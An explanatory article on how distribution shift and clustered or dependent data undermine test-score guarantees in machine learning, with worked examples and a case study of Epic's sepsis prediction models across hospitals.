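# When deployment data break the IID assumption in machine learning

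## What the IID assumption says and what depends on it

Machine learning builds prediction rules from examples. A developer gathers cases with known answers, such as scans with a confirmed diagnosis, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. In deployment, the rule predicts answers for new cases, where nobody knows the answer yet. Statistical learning theory studies how accurate those predictions will be. Almost all of its guarantees assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that no example carries information about another and all of them come from the same source.

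Deployment usually breaks the IID assumption. For example, a hospital replaces its scanners, or spammers change their wording to get past a filter. Distribution shift is any difference between how probable cases are in the training data and in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, lists it among the problems that classical theory cannot settle alone. Examining the parts of the assumption separately helps explain why, because each can fail without the others and needs a different repair.

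### Samples, losses and risk

Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts scans into "disease" and "no disease". The training sample consists of $n$ pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, each a scan $x$ with its correct label $y$. The theory treats every pair as a draw from a probability distribution $P$, the training distribution, which nobody observes directly. A model $h$ is any rule that turns a scan into a predicted label.

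A loss function $\ell$ assigns a number to each prediction according to how bad a mistake it is. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. In practice, some mistakes are often worse than others. The university textbook *Machine Learning* (Seldin, 2026) gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a missed fire means losing the house and a false alarm means paying 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. If the same alarm were installed in a more expensive house, the loss for a missed fire would be larger.

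Risk is the expected loss of a model under a stated distribution:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big].$$

With zero-one loss this is the long-run error rate on cases from $P$. It is the number everyone wants and nobody can compute, since computing it would take every possible scan with its label. What a developer can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the examples at hand:

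$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Training is, roughly, a search for the model with the lowest empirical risk, and this selection makes empirical risk an unreliable estimate of the chosen model's true risk. Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland*, gives the extreme case of a look-up table that stores every training answer and returns a default for anything else. The table has the lowest possible empirical risk but is useless. Seldin calculates the error in a similar case, where a model predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or odd day. The model can choose any possible rule after seeing at most half the students. It can fit every student it has seen but can only guess for the rest, so its expected error is at least 25% even though its training error is zero.

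The developer therefore runs a held-out test, keeping some examples out of training and measuring the finished model on those. The rest of this section examines how far that measurement can be trusted.

### Three claims in one phrase

Anyone who calls the data IID and quotes a test score as a forecast of performance in use is making three claims. The first is independence, which means that knowing one example doesn't change the probabilities for another. The second is a common distribution, which means that every example in the sample comes from the same $P$. The third is that the cases the system will meet in deployment also come from $P$, so $Q = P$, where $Q$ is the deployment distribution. Strictly, IID covers only the first two. Seldin lists the match with new data as a separate assumption and gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied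 to Twitter.

Textbooks do conflate these conditions. Scardapane explains independence as a data set having "no bias in its collection", and illustrates its failure with car photographs taken near a Tesla dealership. But those photographs can be independent of one another and still come from the wrong distribution, and the remedy is to photograph cars elsewhere. Fifty photographs of one parked car are not independent, even on a typical street, and the remedy is to photograph more cars. His other examples each involve one condition more clearly. Photographs collected over several decades weaken the assumption of a common distribution, because car models change. A data set from Italy may work in Milan but fail in Tokyo, because the deployment match breaks down there.

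### The argument for trusting a test score

Let $Z_i$ be the loss on the $i$-th test example, somewhere between 0 and 1. The test score is the average of the $Z_i$.

The argument requires a fixed model. If the developer chose $h$ without looking at the test examples, then, given $h$, those examples are still ordinary draws from $P$. This no longer holds if the developer tried several models and kept the one with the best test score. Seldin insists that what matters is how the developer used the data, not whether they are called a "test set".

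With $h$ fixed, the common distribution gives each $Z_i$ the expected value $R_P(h)$. Their average has the same expected value, so the score is an unbiased estimate of $R_P(h)$. This step doesn't require independence, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent.

Being right on average is not much comfort to someone with a single test set. The score also has to land close to the risk, and that takes independence. The variance of an average of $n$ losses is

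$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(Z_i) + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(Z_i,Z_j)\Big).$$

The variance of an average of $n$ variables is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. Independence makes every covariance zero, which leaves $n$ terms in the sum, so the variance shrinks like $1/n$. If the covariances stay positive, the sum has about $n^2$ terms, and the variance need not shrink at all. Seldin sets an exercise to find identically distributed variables whose average never approaches its expected value. One solution is to flip a fair coin once and write down the result, 0 or 1, $n$ times. The expected value is one half, but the average is 0 or 1 for any $n$.

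Hoeffding's inequality sharpens the variance argument into a guarantee. For independent losses between 0 and 1 with mean $R_P$,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R - R_P| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Its proof uses independence at one point, where the expectation of a product of exponentials splits into a product of expectations. Setting the right-hand side to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving gives the margin:

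$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the margin is $\sqrt{3.69/20{,}000} = 0.0136$, so the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. Halving the margin takes four times the data. The 95% refers to random draws of the test set. At most about one test set in twenty will give a measured error that is off by more than the margin, and it can't be identified from its score.

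Hoeffding's bound does not depend on the size of the model or the subject matter. It is wider than the margin from the usual normal approximation because it allows for the worst possible variance and holds at every sample size. The normal approximation treats the average as bell-shaped and uses the observed variance. With a measured error of 5%, it gives a margin of only $1.96\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/10{,}000}$, or 0.4 points.

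It also scales with the largest possible loss. In the fire-alarm example, losses run up to 3,000,000 kroner, so 10,000 test cases determine the expected cost per case only to within about 41,000 kroner. Calling out the brigade every time would cost 2,000 kroner per case. When mistakes are rare and very expensive, a test that looks large enough can guarantee very little, even if every assumption holds.

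Choosing the best model on the test set violates the assumption, but the effect on the error margin can be calculated. In the two-sided form of Seldin's bound for a finite set of $M$ models, the term $\ln(2/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(2M/\delta)$. Choosing the best of 100 models on the same 10,000 examples raises the margin from 1.4 to 2.0 points, which is tolerable if someone recorded how many models were compared.

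All of this concerns $R_P$. The last step, from "the error is about 5% under $P$" to "the error will be about 5% in use", relies on the deployment match to replace $P$ with $Q$. This step requires no calculation, so it is easy to take without noticing.

### A 5% error that becomes 17%

Take a classifier that errs on 2% of easy cases and 32% of hard ones. In the training distribution 90% of cases are easy and 10% hard, so

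$$R_P = 0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 32\% = 5\%.$$

A test on 10,000 independent cases from $P$ returns something near 5%, and Hoeffding's bound puts the true figure, for a score of exactly 5%, between 3.6% and 6.4%. Then the system goes to a specialist clinic where half the cases are hard:

$$R_Q = 0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 32\% = 17\%.$$

The model's error rates on easy and hard cases are the same as before. The 17% error rate lies far outside the interval, but not because the test was unlucky. The interval was for $R_P$, which is still 5%. The bound is true, but it doesn't cover the error rate the clinic wanted to know.

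Smaller shifts than the specialist clinic's can also cause trouble. Each extra percentage point of hard cases adds 0.3 points of error, so a rise in their share from 10% to 14.5% moves the error by as much as the Hoeffding margin. A rise to 11.4% is enough to match the narrower normal margin. Few organisations know the mix of their incoming cases that precisely. $Q$ can also differ from $P$ because the right answers change or because the system's outputs alter what arrives next.

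### When only independence fails

Independence can fail even when $Q$ equals $P$. Suppose the 10,000 test images come from 200 patients, with 50 images each. If the patients are a representative sample of future patients, the expected score is still $R_P$. But the model tends to be right or wrong together on images of the same patient.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how strongly. It is 0 if images of the same patient are no more alike in their losses than images of different patients, and 1 if the model always gets all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. Note that the correlation is between losses, not between pictures. For clusters of equal size $m$, the survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect gives the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the average:

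$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With $m = 50$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is $1 + 49 \times 0.5 = 25.5$. Dividing 10,000 by 25.5 gives an effective sample size of about 390, which is the number of independent images that would give an equally precise estimate. The margin grows by the square root of 25.5, roughly fivefold, from 0.4 points to 2.2.

| Within-patient correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin at 5% error (normal approximation) |
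|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.4 points |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | about 1,690 | 1.0 points |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | about 390 | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 3.0 points |

The last row shows the limit that *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes for health surveys, where the effective sample size falls to the number of clusters when subjects within a cluster are identical. More images of the same people add little information. At a correlation of 0.5, fifty images from each of 200 patients are equivalent to about 390 independent images, and a million from each would be equivalent to 400.

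Such a correlation can arise if difficulty varies by patient, so that each patient's images are either all easy or all hard. In the running example, that alone produces a correlation of 0.17 and a margin of 1.3 points. The margin is this wide because the test now contains 200 draws of "easy or hard" instead of 10,000, so the share of hard patients could plausibly fall anywhere from 6% to 14%. A correlation of 0.5 requires a stronger effect, such as a model that fails on nearly every image of a few patients.

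Effective sample size describes variance, so it cannot replace $n$ in Hoeffding's formula. The formula requires independent terms, and here only the patients are independent. Applied to the 200 patient averages, it gives a margin of 9.6 points instead of 1.4. Guaranteeing a narrower margin without assumptions about the correlation requires recruiting more patients.

Similar cases occur in medical imaging. *Ultrasonography in the Diagnosis of Adnexal Lesions* describes earlier studies that used 100 to 130 images of the same lesion without statistical adjustment. In *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer*, the records did not link images to patients, so the analysis treated each image as a separate observation and nobody could check the clustering afterwards. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson’s disease care* also lacked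 patient numbers for its 1,813 hospital episodes, but its analysis calculated the design effect for a grid of plausible cluster sizes and correlations. For every result, it recorded the weakest correlation that would overturn statistical significance. This takes little work and lets clinicians judge whether a correlation that strong is plausible.

Cluster identifiers let us estimate the correlation within clusters from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) does this for tests of language models by using clustered standard errors, which add to the ordinary variance the product of deviations for every pair of questions in the same cluster. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the naive one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats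 the same mathematics questions in many languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The effect of clustering therefore varies widely between tests, and we can't determine it from the number of questions alone.

Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. If a language model answers one question ten times, treating those answers as independent draws understates the error. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles both kinds of cluster with a bootstrap that recomputes the score on many artificial test sets, each made by resampling whole clusters from the real test set rather than single answers.

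Most of these corrections rely on a normal approximation that suits large tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests where the true value was known, and found that nominal 95% intervals on 100 independent questions contained it only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the normal interval for its error rate contains only zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, allows an error rate of up to 16%. Intervals with the clustered correction also contained the true value too rarely in their small clustered tests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters from econometrics. A test with 200 patients as clusters meets that minimum, but one with a dozen hospitals as clusters does not.

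### Exchangeability and mixing

Full independence is more than some arguments need. A sequence of examples is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged, so that the order carries no information. IID examples are always exchangeable, but not the other way round. Scans drawn without replacement from a finite archive are exchangeable and slightly dependent, since a scan that has come out cannot come out again. (Hoeffding's bound happens to survive that particular dependence.)

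Exchangeability is enough to justify comparing a new case with old ones. If the next case is exchangeable with 99 earlier ones, its loss is equally likely to hold any rank among the hundred, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most 1%. This requires neither independence nor knowledge of $P$. Exchangeability also keeps a test score unbiased for a model fixed beforehand, because swapping a new case with a test case would not change the joint distribution of the data.

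Exchangeability does not guarantee that the average loss converges to the overall risk. If a coin is flipped once and the result is copied $n$ times, the sequence is exchangeable, but that one flip determines its average. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if one random draw first fixed a distribution and all examples then came independently from it. The average loss therefore converges to the risk under that distribution. If the hidden draw is the choice of hospital, a long test at one hospital gives an excellent estimate of the risk there, but only a single observation about hospitals in general.

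Assuming only exchangeability does not help with distribution shift either. At the specialist clinic, the next case is more likely to be hard than any test case was, so swapping the two changes the joint distribution. Shuffling the data before splitting them cannot remove the shift, but it can hide it. A random split of the 10,000 images puts images of the same patient into both the training and test sets, so the test images resemble the training images more than a new patient's images will. *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics*, a brain-tumour study with 224 examinations of 168 patients, avoids this by putting all of a patient's examinations on the same side of the split. It also resamples whole patients to compute its intervals. For data that arrive over time, Seldin recommends keeping the order, training on the earlier examples and validating on the later ones, to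 estimate the variation from one period to the next.

Time series need a different relaxation. A sensor's readings today resemble yesterday's, so the data are dependent, but today's readings may be nearly unrelated to last year's. Mixing conditions formalize this by requiring an event before some date and an event at least $k$ steps after it to become nearly independent as $k$ grows. That is, the difference between the probability that both happen and the product of their separate probabilities goes to zero. An analyst can then cut the series into blocks, leave gaps between them and treat the blocks as almost independent.

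Under mixing, averages therefore still converge, but the effective sample size is smaller. If the correlation between losses is 0.9 from one step to the next and decays geometrically, the variance of a long average is $(1+0.9)/(1-0.9) = 19$ times what it would be for independent losses, so 10,000 losses give an average about as precise as 530 independent ones would. The copied coin fails the mixing condition because its first and last entries agree however far apart they are. A series can also satisfy the condition while its distribution drifts, so forecasting requires the further assumption that the process stays the same.

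### Sampling error and the gap between R_Q and R_P

The distance between a test score and the error in deployment splits into two terms:

$$R_Q - \hat R = \underbrace{(R_P - \hat R)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(R_Q - R_P)}_{\text{gap}}.$$

Test size, clustering and fading dependence affect only the sampling error. More independent examples from $P$ shrink that error by an amount an analyst can calculate. The gap between the risk under $P$ and the error in deployment does not depend on the test size $n$. With a million independent test cases, Hoeffding's margin for the running example falls to 0.14 points, but the deployed error is still 12 points above the risk under $P$. The larger test may even do harm, because people are less likely to question an error figure of "5.0%, plus or minus 0.1".

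In the example, the share of hard cases rises by 40 percentage points, and the model's error rate is 30 points higher on hard cases than on easy ones, so the gap is $0.4 \times 30 = 12$ points. The gap requires both factors. If the model had erred on 5% of easy and hard cases alike, changing the mix would not have changed its overall error. The gap can also be negative. A clinic that sees only easy cases gets an error of 2%, which is lower than the error expected under $P$. So a difference between $Q$ and $P$ does not by itself show that a deployment is unsound. The difference raises the error only if it gives more weight to cases where the model is weak, and checking this takes some information about $Q$.

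Unlike more test data, more training data from $P$ change the model and therefore both risks. They may well improve it on hard cases, but training on $P$ minimises an average in which hard cases have a weight of one tenth, so the improvement can be on easy cases instead. Suppose that extra data halve the error on easy cases to 1% and leave the error on hard cases at 32%. The error then falls from 5% to 4.1% under $P$ and from 17% to 16.5% at the clinic, so the gap between them widens from 12 points to 12.4.

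## Working out how deployment data will differ from training data

More data from $P$ cannot close the gap between $R_Q$ and $R_P$, so someone has to work out how $Q$ will differ from $P$. Nobody has a sample from $Q$ before deployment, but people usually know something about it, for example that the new hospital treats older patients or owns a different scanner. The harm to a model ranges from none to severe depending on the kind of difference, so it helps to identify the kind before looking for a remedy.

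### Two ways to factor the distribution

A case is an input $x$ with its right answer $y$. Its probability factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ can always be factored as $P(x)P(y\mid x)$, which starts from how common each input is, or as $P(y)P(x\mid y)$, which starts from how common each answer is. The main types of shift differ in which factor changes between training and deployment.

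In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become common, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

If a model gave the right probability for every input under $P$, it still does so after a covariate shift. Its error rate can rise because ambiguous inputs become more common, but no other model could do better on them. Real models are right about some inputs and wrong about others. Write $r(x)$ for the model's expected loss on input $x$, and $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ for the factor by which that input becomes more common. Then

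$$R_Q - R_P = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,r(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[r(X)] = \mathrm{Cov}_P\big(w(X),\,r(X)\big),$$

where the last step uses the fact that the factors $w$ average to 1 under $P$. The covariance is positive at the specialist clinic, because the hard cases that become more common there are the ones the model handles badly.

In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For example, more patients have flu during a flu season, but those with flu have the usual symptoms. Label shift is plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Covariate shift is more plausible when the input comes before the label, as when a lender predicts default from an applicant's job and income.

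Label shift makes a model's probabilities wrong even if they were exactly right on $P$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of illness given $x$ change as follows:

$$\frac{Q(y{=}1\mid x)}{Q(y{=}0\mid x)} = \frac{P(y{=}1\mid x)}{P(y{=}0\mid x)} \times \frac{Q(y{=}1)/Q(y{=}0)}{P(y{=}1)/P(y{=}0)}.$$

The last factor is the same for every patient, so the model still ranks patients in the right order, but all its odds are off by one common factor.

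In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, a website rewrites its rules, and a post that it allowed last month is now a violation. (Label shift also changes $P(y\mid x)$, as the formula shows, so the term "concept shift" is best kept for changes that new answer frequencies cannot explain.) If the right answer reverses for a tenth of the inputs, a previously perfect model is now wrong 10% of the time. The inputs may look exactly as before, so checking them alone may not reveal the shift.

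### A 90% accurate test at 2% prevalence

Suppose a developer builds a diagnostic test on a sample in which half the patients are ill. The test has 90% sensitivity, so it raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients, and 90% specificity, so it clears 90% of healthy ones. A clinic then uses it to screen a population in which 2% are ill. If this is a pure label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. For 10,000 patients the results are:

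| | Development (50% ill) | Screening (2% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 5,000 | 200 |
| True alarms | 4,500 | 180 |
| False alarms | 500 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 90% | 15.5% |
| Share of cleared patients who are ill | 10% | 0.2% |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |

The odds formula gives the same answer. In development, the odds of illness after an alarm were 9:1. The odds of illness before the test have since fallen from 1:1 to 1:49, so the odds after an alarm are now 9:49.

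The error rate has not changed ($R_Q = R_P$), yet a doctor who still trusts the alarms will be wrong about five times in six. The error rate is a poor guide here anyway, since a rule that never raised an alarm would have an error rate of only 2%. Anyone judging the deployment should look at the number people will act on, which here is the share of alarms that are true. With 49 false alarms for every 9 true ones, responding to an alarm is worthwhile only if ignoring an ill patient does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

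Developers often create this shift themselves. Ill patients are rare, so developers collect equal numbers of ill and healthy cases to give the model enough examples of illness. They then report the share of alarms that were correct in that balanced sample.

### Changes in the mix of subgroups

A population is a mixture of groups, such as emergency patients and patients recovering from surgery. If $g$ stands for the group, then

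$$P(x,y) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(x,y\mid g),$$

and the mix $P(g)$ can change while nothing changes within any group. When the inputs reveal the group, the result is a covariate shift. When they don't, and the right answer depends on the group, it looks like a concept shift.

Suppose that, among patients with certain symptoms, 10% of the vaccinated and 40% of the unvaccinated have measles, and that the records omit vaccination. If the training data contain equal numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated patients with those symptoms, their overall probability of measles is 25%. In a district where 90% of such patients are unvaccinated, it is 37%, even though the probability within each group is the same. Recording vaccination would turn this apparent concept shift into a covariate shift, which a good model can handle.

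### Inputs outside the training support

Everything so far assumes that the training distribution $P$ could have produced the new cases. Where $P(x) = 0$, $P(y\mid x)$ is undefined, and no amount of data from $P$ would have taught the model the answer. Its output depends on how the training procedure extrapolates. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. They contrast this with a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images. The model may fail on both signs, but more data from $P$ would help only with the European one.

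Correct answers can also lie outside the support of the training distribution. A classifier that chooses among ten diseases must be wrong about every patient who has an eleventh, so if 5% of patients have it, the error rate is at least 5%. Hodge and colleagues use a new class as an example of label shift. This is a loose use of the term, because label shift requires $P(x\mid y)$ to stay the same, and $P(x\mid y)$ is undefined for a class that never occurs under $P$.

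### Questions to ask before deployment

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) warn in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that predicted probabilities need extreme care if the process that produces the data changes between training and deployment. A deployer can ask about that process before seeing any cases from $Q$.

| Question | A difference that matters | Shift to expect |
|---|---|---|
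| Who is in the data? | The archive covers everyone who came to the emergency department, but the tool will score only admitted patients | New mix of subgroups, usually with label shift; inputs outside the support if a group was missing |
| Where do they come from? | A car designed for US roads goes to the UK | Covariate shift; inputs outside the support where road layouts are new |
| When? | Fraud has become more common, or a new kind has appeared | Label shift for known kinds of fraud; outside the support for the new kind |
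| With which instrument? | Images are blurrier, or a sensor reports in another unit | Covariate shift if the images still mean the same; concept shift if the same reading means something else |
| Who assigned the labels? | Billing codes supplied the training labels, but doctors will judge the results | Concept shift |
| Who gains by changing the inputs? | Spammers reword their messages | Covariate shift towards the model's weak cases; concept shift as old signals lose their meaning |

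The type of shift that a change of instrument causes is easy to get wrong because it depends on exactly what the model receives as input, so it helps to write that down first. Hodge and colleagues list a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit as a cause of covariate shift, which is correct if $x$ stands for the weather. But the model receives a number, and a reading of 30 means a warm day in Celsius and frost in Fahrenheit. The right answer for the same number has changed, so this is a concept shift.

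The question about who gains matters because an adversary chooses the shift. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) similarly separates errors under natural shift from adversarial errors, because engineering guidelines treat natural disturbances as a safety problem and deliberate exploitation as a security problem. A change of season may make difficult inputs more or less common, so the covariance above can have either sign. A spammer who finds a message that gets through will deliberately send more like it, which makes the covariance positive.

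### Shifts that researchers measured between 2019 and 2023

Even a careful attempt to reproduce $P$ can miss it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for years to compare image classifiers. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which in the terms used here is mainly a covariate shift. Years of choosing models by their score on the old test set could have inflated those scores, but classifiers that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin, which is not what overfitting to the old test set would produce.

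Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in *WILDS* with shifts that arise in practice, such as tumour images from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from camera traps in new places. Models trained in the standard way did substantially worse out of distribution on every dataset. The benchmark shows that changes of place and time matter in many fields. However, its designers looked for datasets where performance dropped, so it cannot show how often this happens in ordinary deployments.

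Both projects deal largely with images, where people can usually recognise the right answer from the input alone. This is less often possible with tables of facts about people. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (also known as WhyShift), Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in tabular data and split each loss of performance into a part due to $P(x)$ and a part due to $P(y\mid x)$. In the first version, changes in $P(y\mid x)$ were the main cause in at least 80% of 169 pairs of source and target populations. In one pair, a model of income was trained on data from California and tested on data from Puerto Rico. The current version covers 172 pairs from eight datasets and still finds that changes in $P(y\mid x)$ are the most common type, although machine learning research has concentrated on covariate shift.

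This is probably because tables leave out much of what determines the answer, as with vaccination in the measles example. Two people with the same age, schooling and occupation code can earn very different amounts in different labour markets. Covariate shift is therefore a poor default assumption for tabular data about people. Wang and colleagues also tested 45 methods in 90,000 configurations and found that algorithms designed for robustness to shift did no better than ordinary ones.

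### Epic's sepsis models in different hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version drew on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

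Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With alerts set to trigger at a score of 6 or more, it flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis.

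The patients, the hospital, the years and the source of the labels had all changed at once. One of the Michigan researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. It is not possible to tell from the study alone how much each change contributed.

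Results from other hospitals rule out the simplest explanation, a change in how common sepsis is. Under pure label shift, a fixed model's AUROC stays the same because it depends only on $P(x\mid y)$. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the first version at nine hospitals of one health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and each hospital's sample had at least 33,000 encounters, so chance cannot explain the spread. The AUROC was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of encounters. Septic patients there must have looked different from septic patients elsewhere, or more like the other patients at the same hospital.

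Not every model transfers poorly. Patel and colleagues also pooled the results for each Epic model that had more than one outside study. The index that predicts a patient's deterioration had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. The sepsis model (0.65) and a model of end-of-life care (0.76, against Epic's 0.89) fell well short of Epic's results.

*The effect of the label definition.* In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compares this version's scores with three definitions of sepsis. The model ran on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to clinicians. The hospital group had trained it using the Sepsis-3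 definition, which is common in clinical research. The other two definitions were SEP-1, which is used for US quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which is used for public health surveillance.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

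The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the share of alarms that are true, averaged over all alarm thresholds. The patients and scores are identical in every row, so only the label changes. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, both measures are worse than under Sepsis-3. Under SEP-1, the AUROC is higher, even though the model wasn't trained on that definition. Fewer patients meet the SEP-1 criteria and a larger share of them die, so they may be easier to recognise. But because they are rarer, a smaller share of alarms is true. A single concept shift can therefore improve one measure and worsen another.

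In the same data, the model's performance also depended on the mix of patients. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and almost none of those patients had sepsis, so part of the overall AUROC of 0.89 comes from distinguishing people who are well enough to go home from people who are not. Among patients whom the hospitals admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A ward that used the model only for those patients would get the lower figure, even though the patients and their labels were the same. Dutta and colleagues found no decline over the study period of almost six months, so in this study the choice of patients affected performance far more than the passage of time did.

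*Several differences at once.* In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own records. It clearly outperformed the first version at all four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught less than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold.

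At that level of sensitivity, 13% of alarms were true at Michigan and 20% at MetroHealth in Ohio. Prevalence alone would have given Michigan the higher share, since sepsis was more than twice as common among its scored patients (4.1% against 1.8%). Michigan's share was lower because its specificity was 83%, compared with 96% at MetroHealth. With MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity, about 39% of Michigan's alarms would have been true.

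Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Michigan's site was a referral centre with more complex patients, and a larger share of its sepsis cases began after the emergency department, where sepsis is harder to predict. Its patients also stayed longer and received a median of 93 scores each, against 11 at MetroHealth, and each score is another chance of a false alarm. Blood tests also differed. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases.

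This is the situation for one of the most widely used predictive models in medicine. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used its second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### One alarm rate with three explanations

Real changes seldom fit a single type of shift, because one event changes several factors. Moving to a referral hospital, for example, brings more sepsis, different kinds of sepsis and different blood-test routines at once. The pure types also exclude one another more often than their definitions suggest. If the label is either ill or healthy, covariate shift leaves the odds of illness unchanged for every input, while label shift multiplies them all by the same factor. If any input can have either label, both can hold only when that factor is 1, which means nothing has shifted.

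So an analyst who sees a change must decide what kind it is, and a wrong choice can be expensive. Return to the test with 90% sensitivity and specificity. In development it raised an alarm for 50% of patients, and at the new clinic it raises one for 11.6%. Nobody has confirmed any diagnoses there yet. At least three explanations fit:

| Assumption | What has changed | Patients who are ill | Alarms that are true |
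|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Illness is rarer | 2% | 16% |
| Covariate shift | Positive readings are rarer, but mean the same as before | 19% | 90% |
| A fault in the instrument | Sensitivity has fallen to 13% | 50% | 57% |

In the covariate case, 90% of the 11.6% of patients with an alarm are ill, as are 10% of the rest, so about 19% of all patients are ill. In the faulty-instrument case, half the patients are still ill, but the test detects only 13% of them. The remaining alarms are false alarms, which occur in 10% of healthy patients.

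The alarm rate is 11.6% in all three clinics, but the doctors should respond differently in each. If illness is rare, they should confirm each alarm before treating anyone. If a positive reading still indicates illness as often as it did in training, they can treat on an alarm, but one in ten of the patients they send home is ill. If the instrument is faulty, they should stop using it, because it misses 87% of ill patients. Collecting more unlabelled cases would only make the estimate of the alarm rate more precise. Confirming the diagnoses of a hundred patients with alarms would separate the explanations, because about 16 would be ill if illness is rare, 90 if positive readings are as reliable as before, and 57 if the instrument is faulty.

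## Checking whether the system changes its own data

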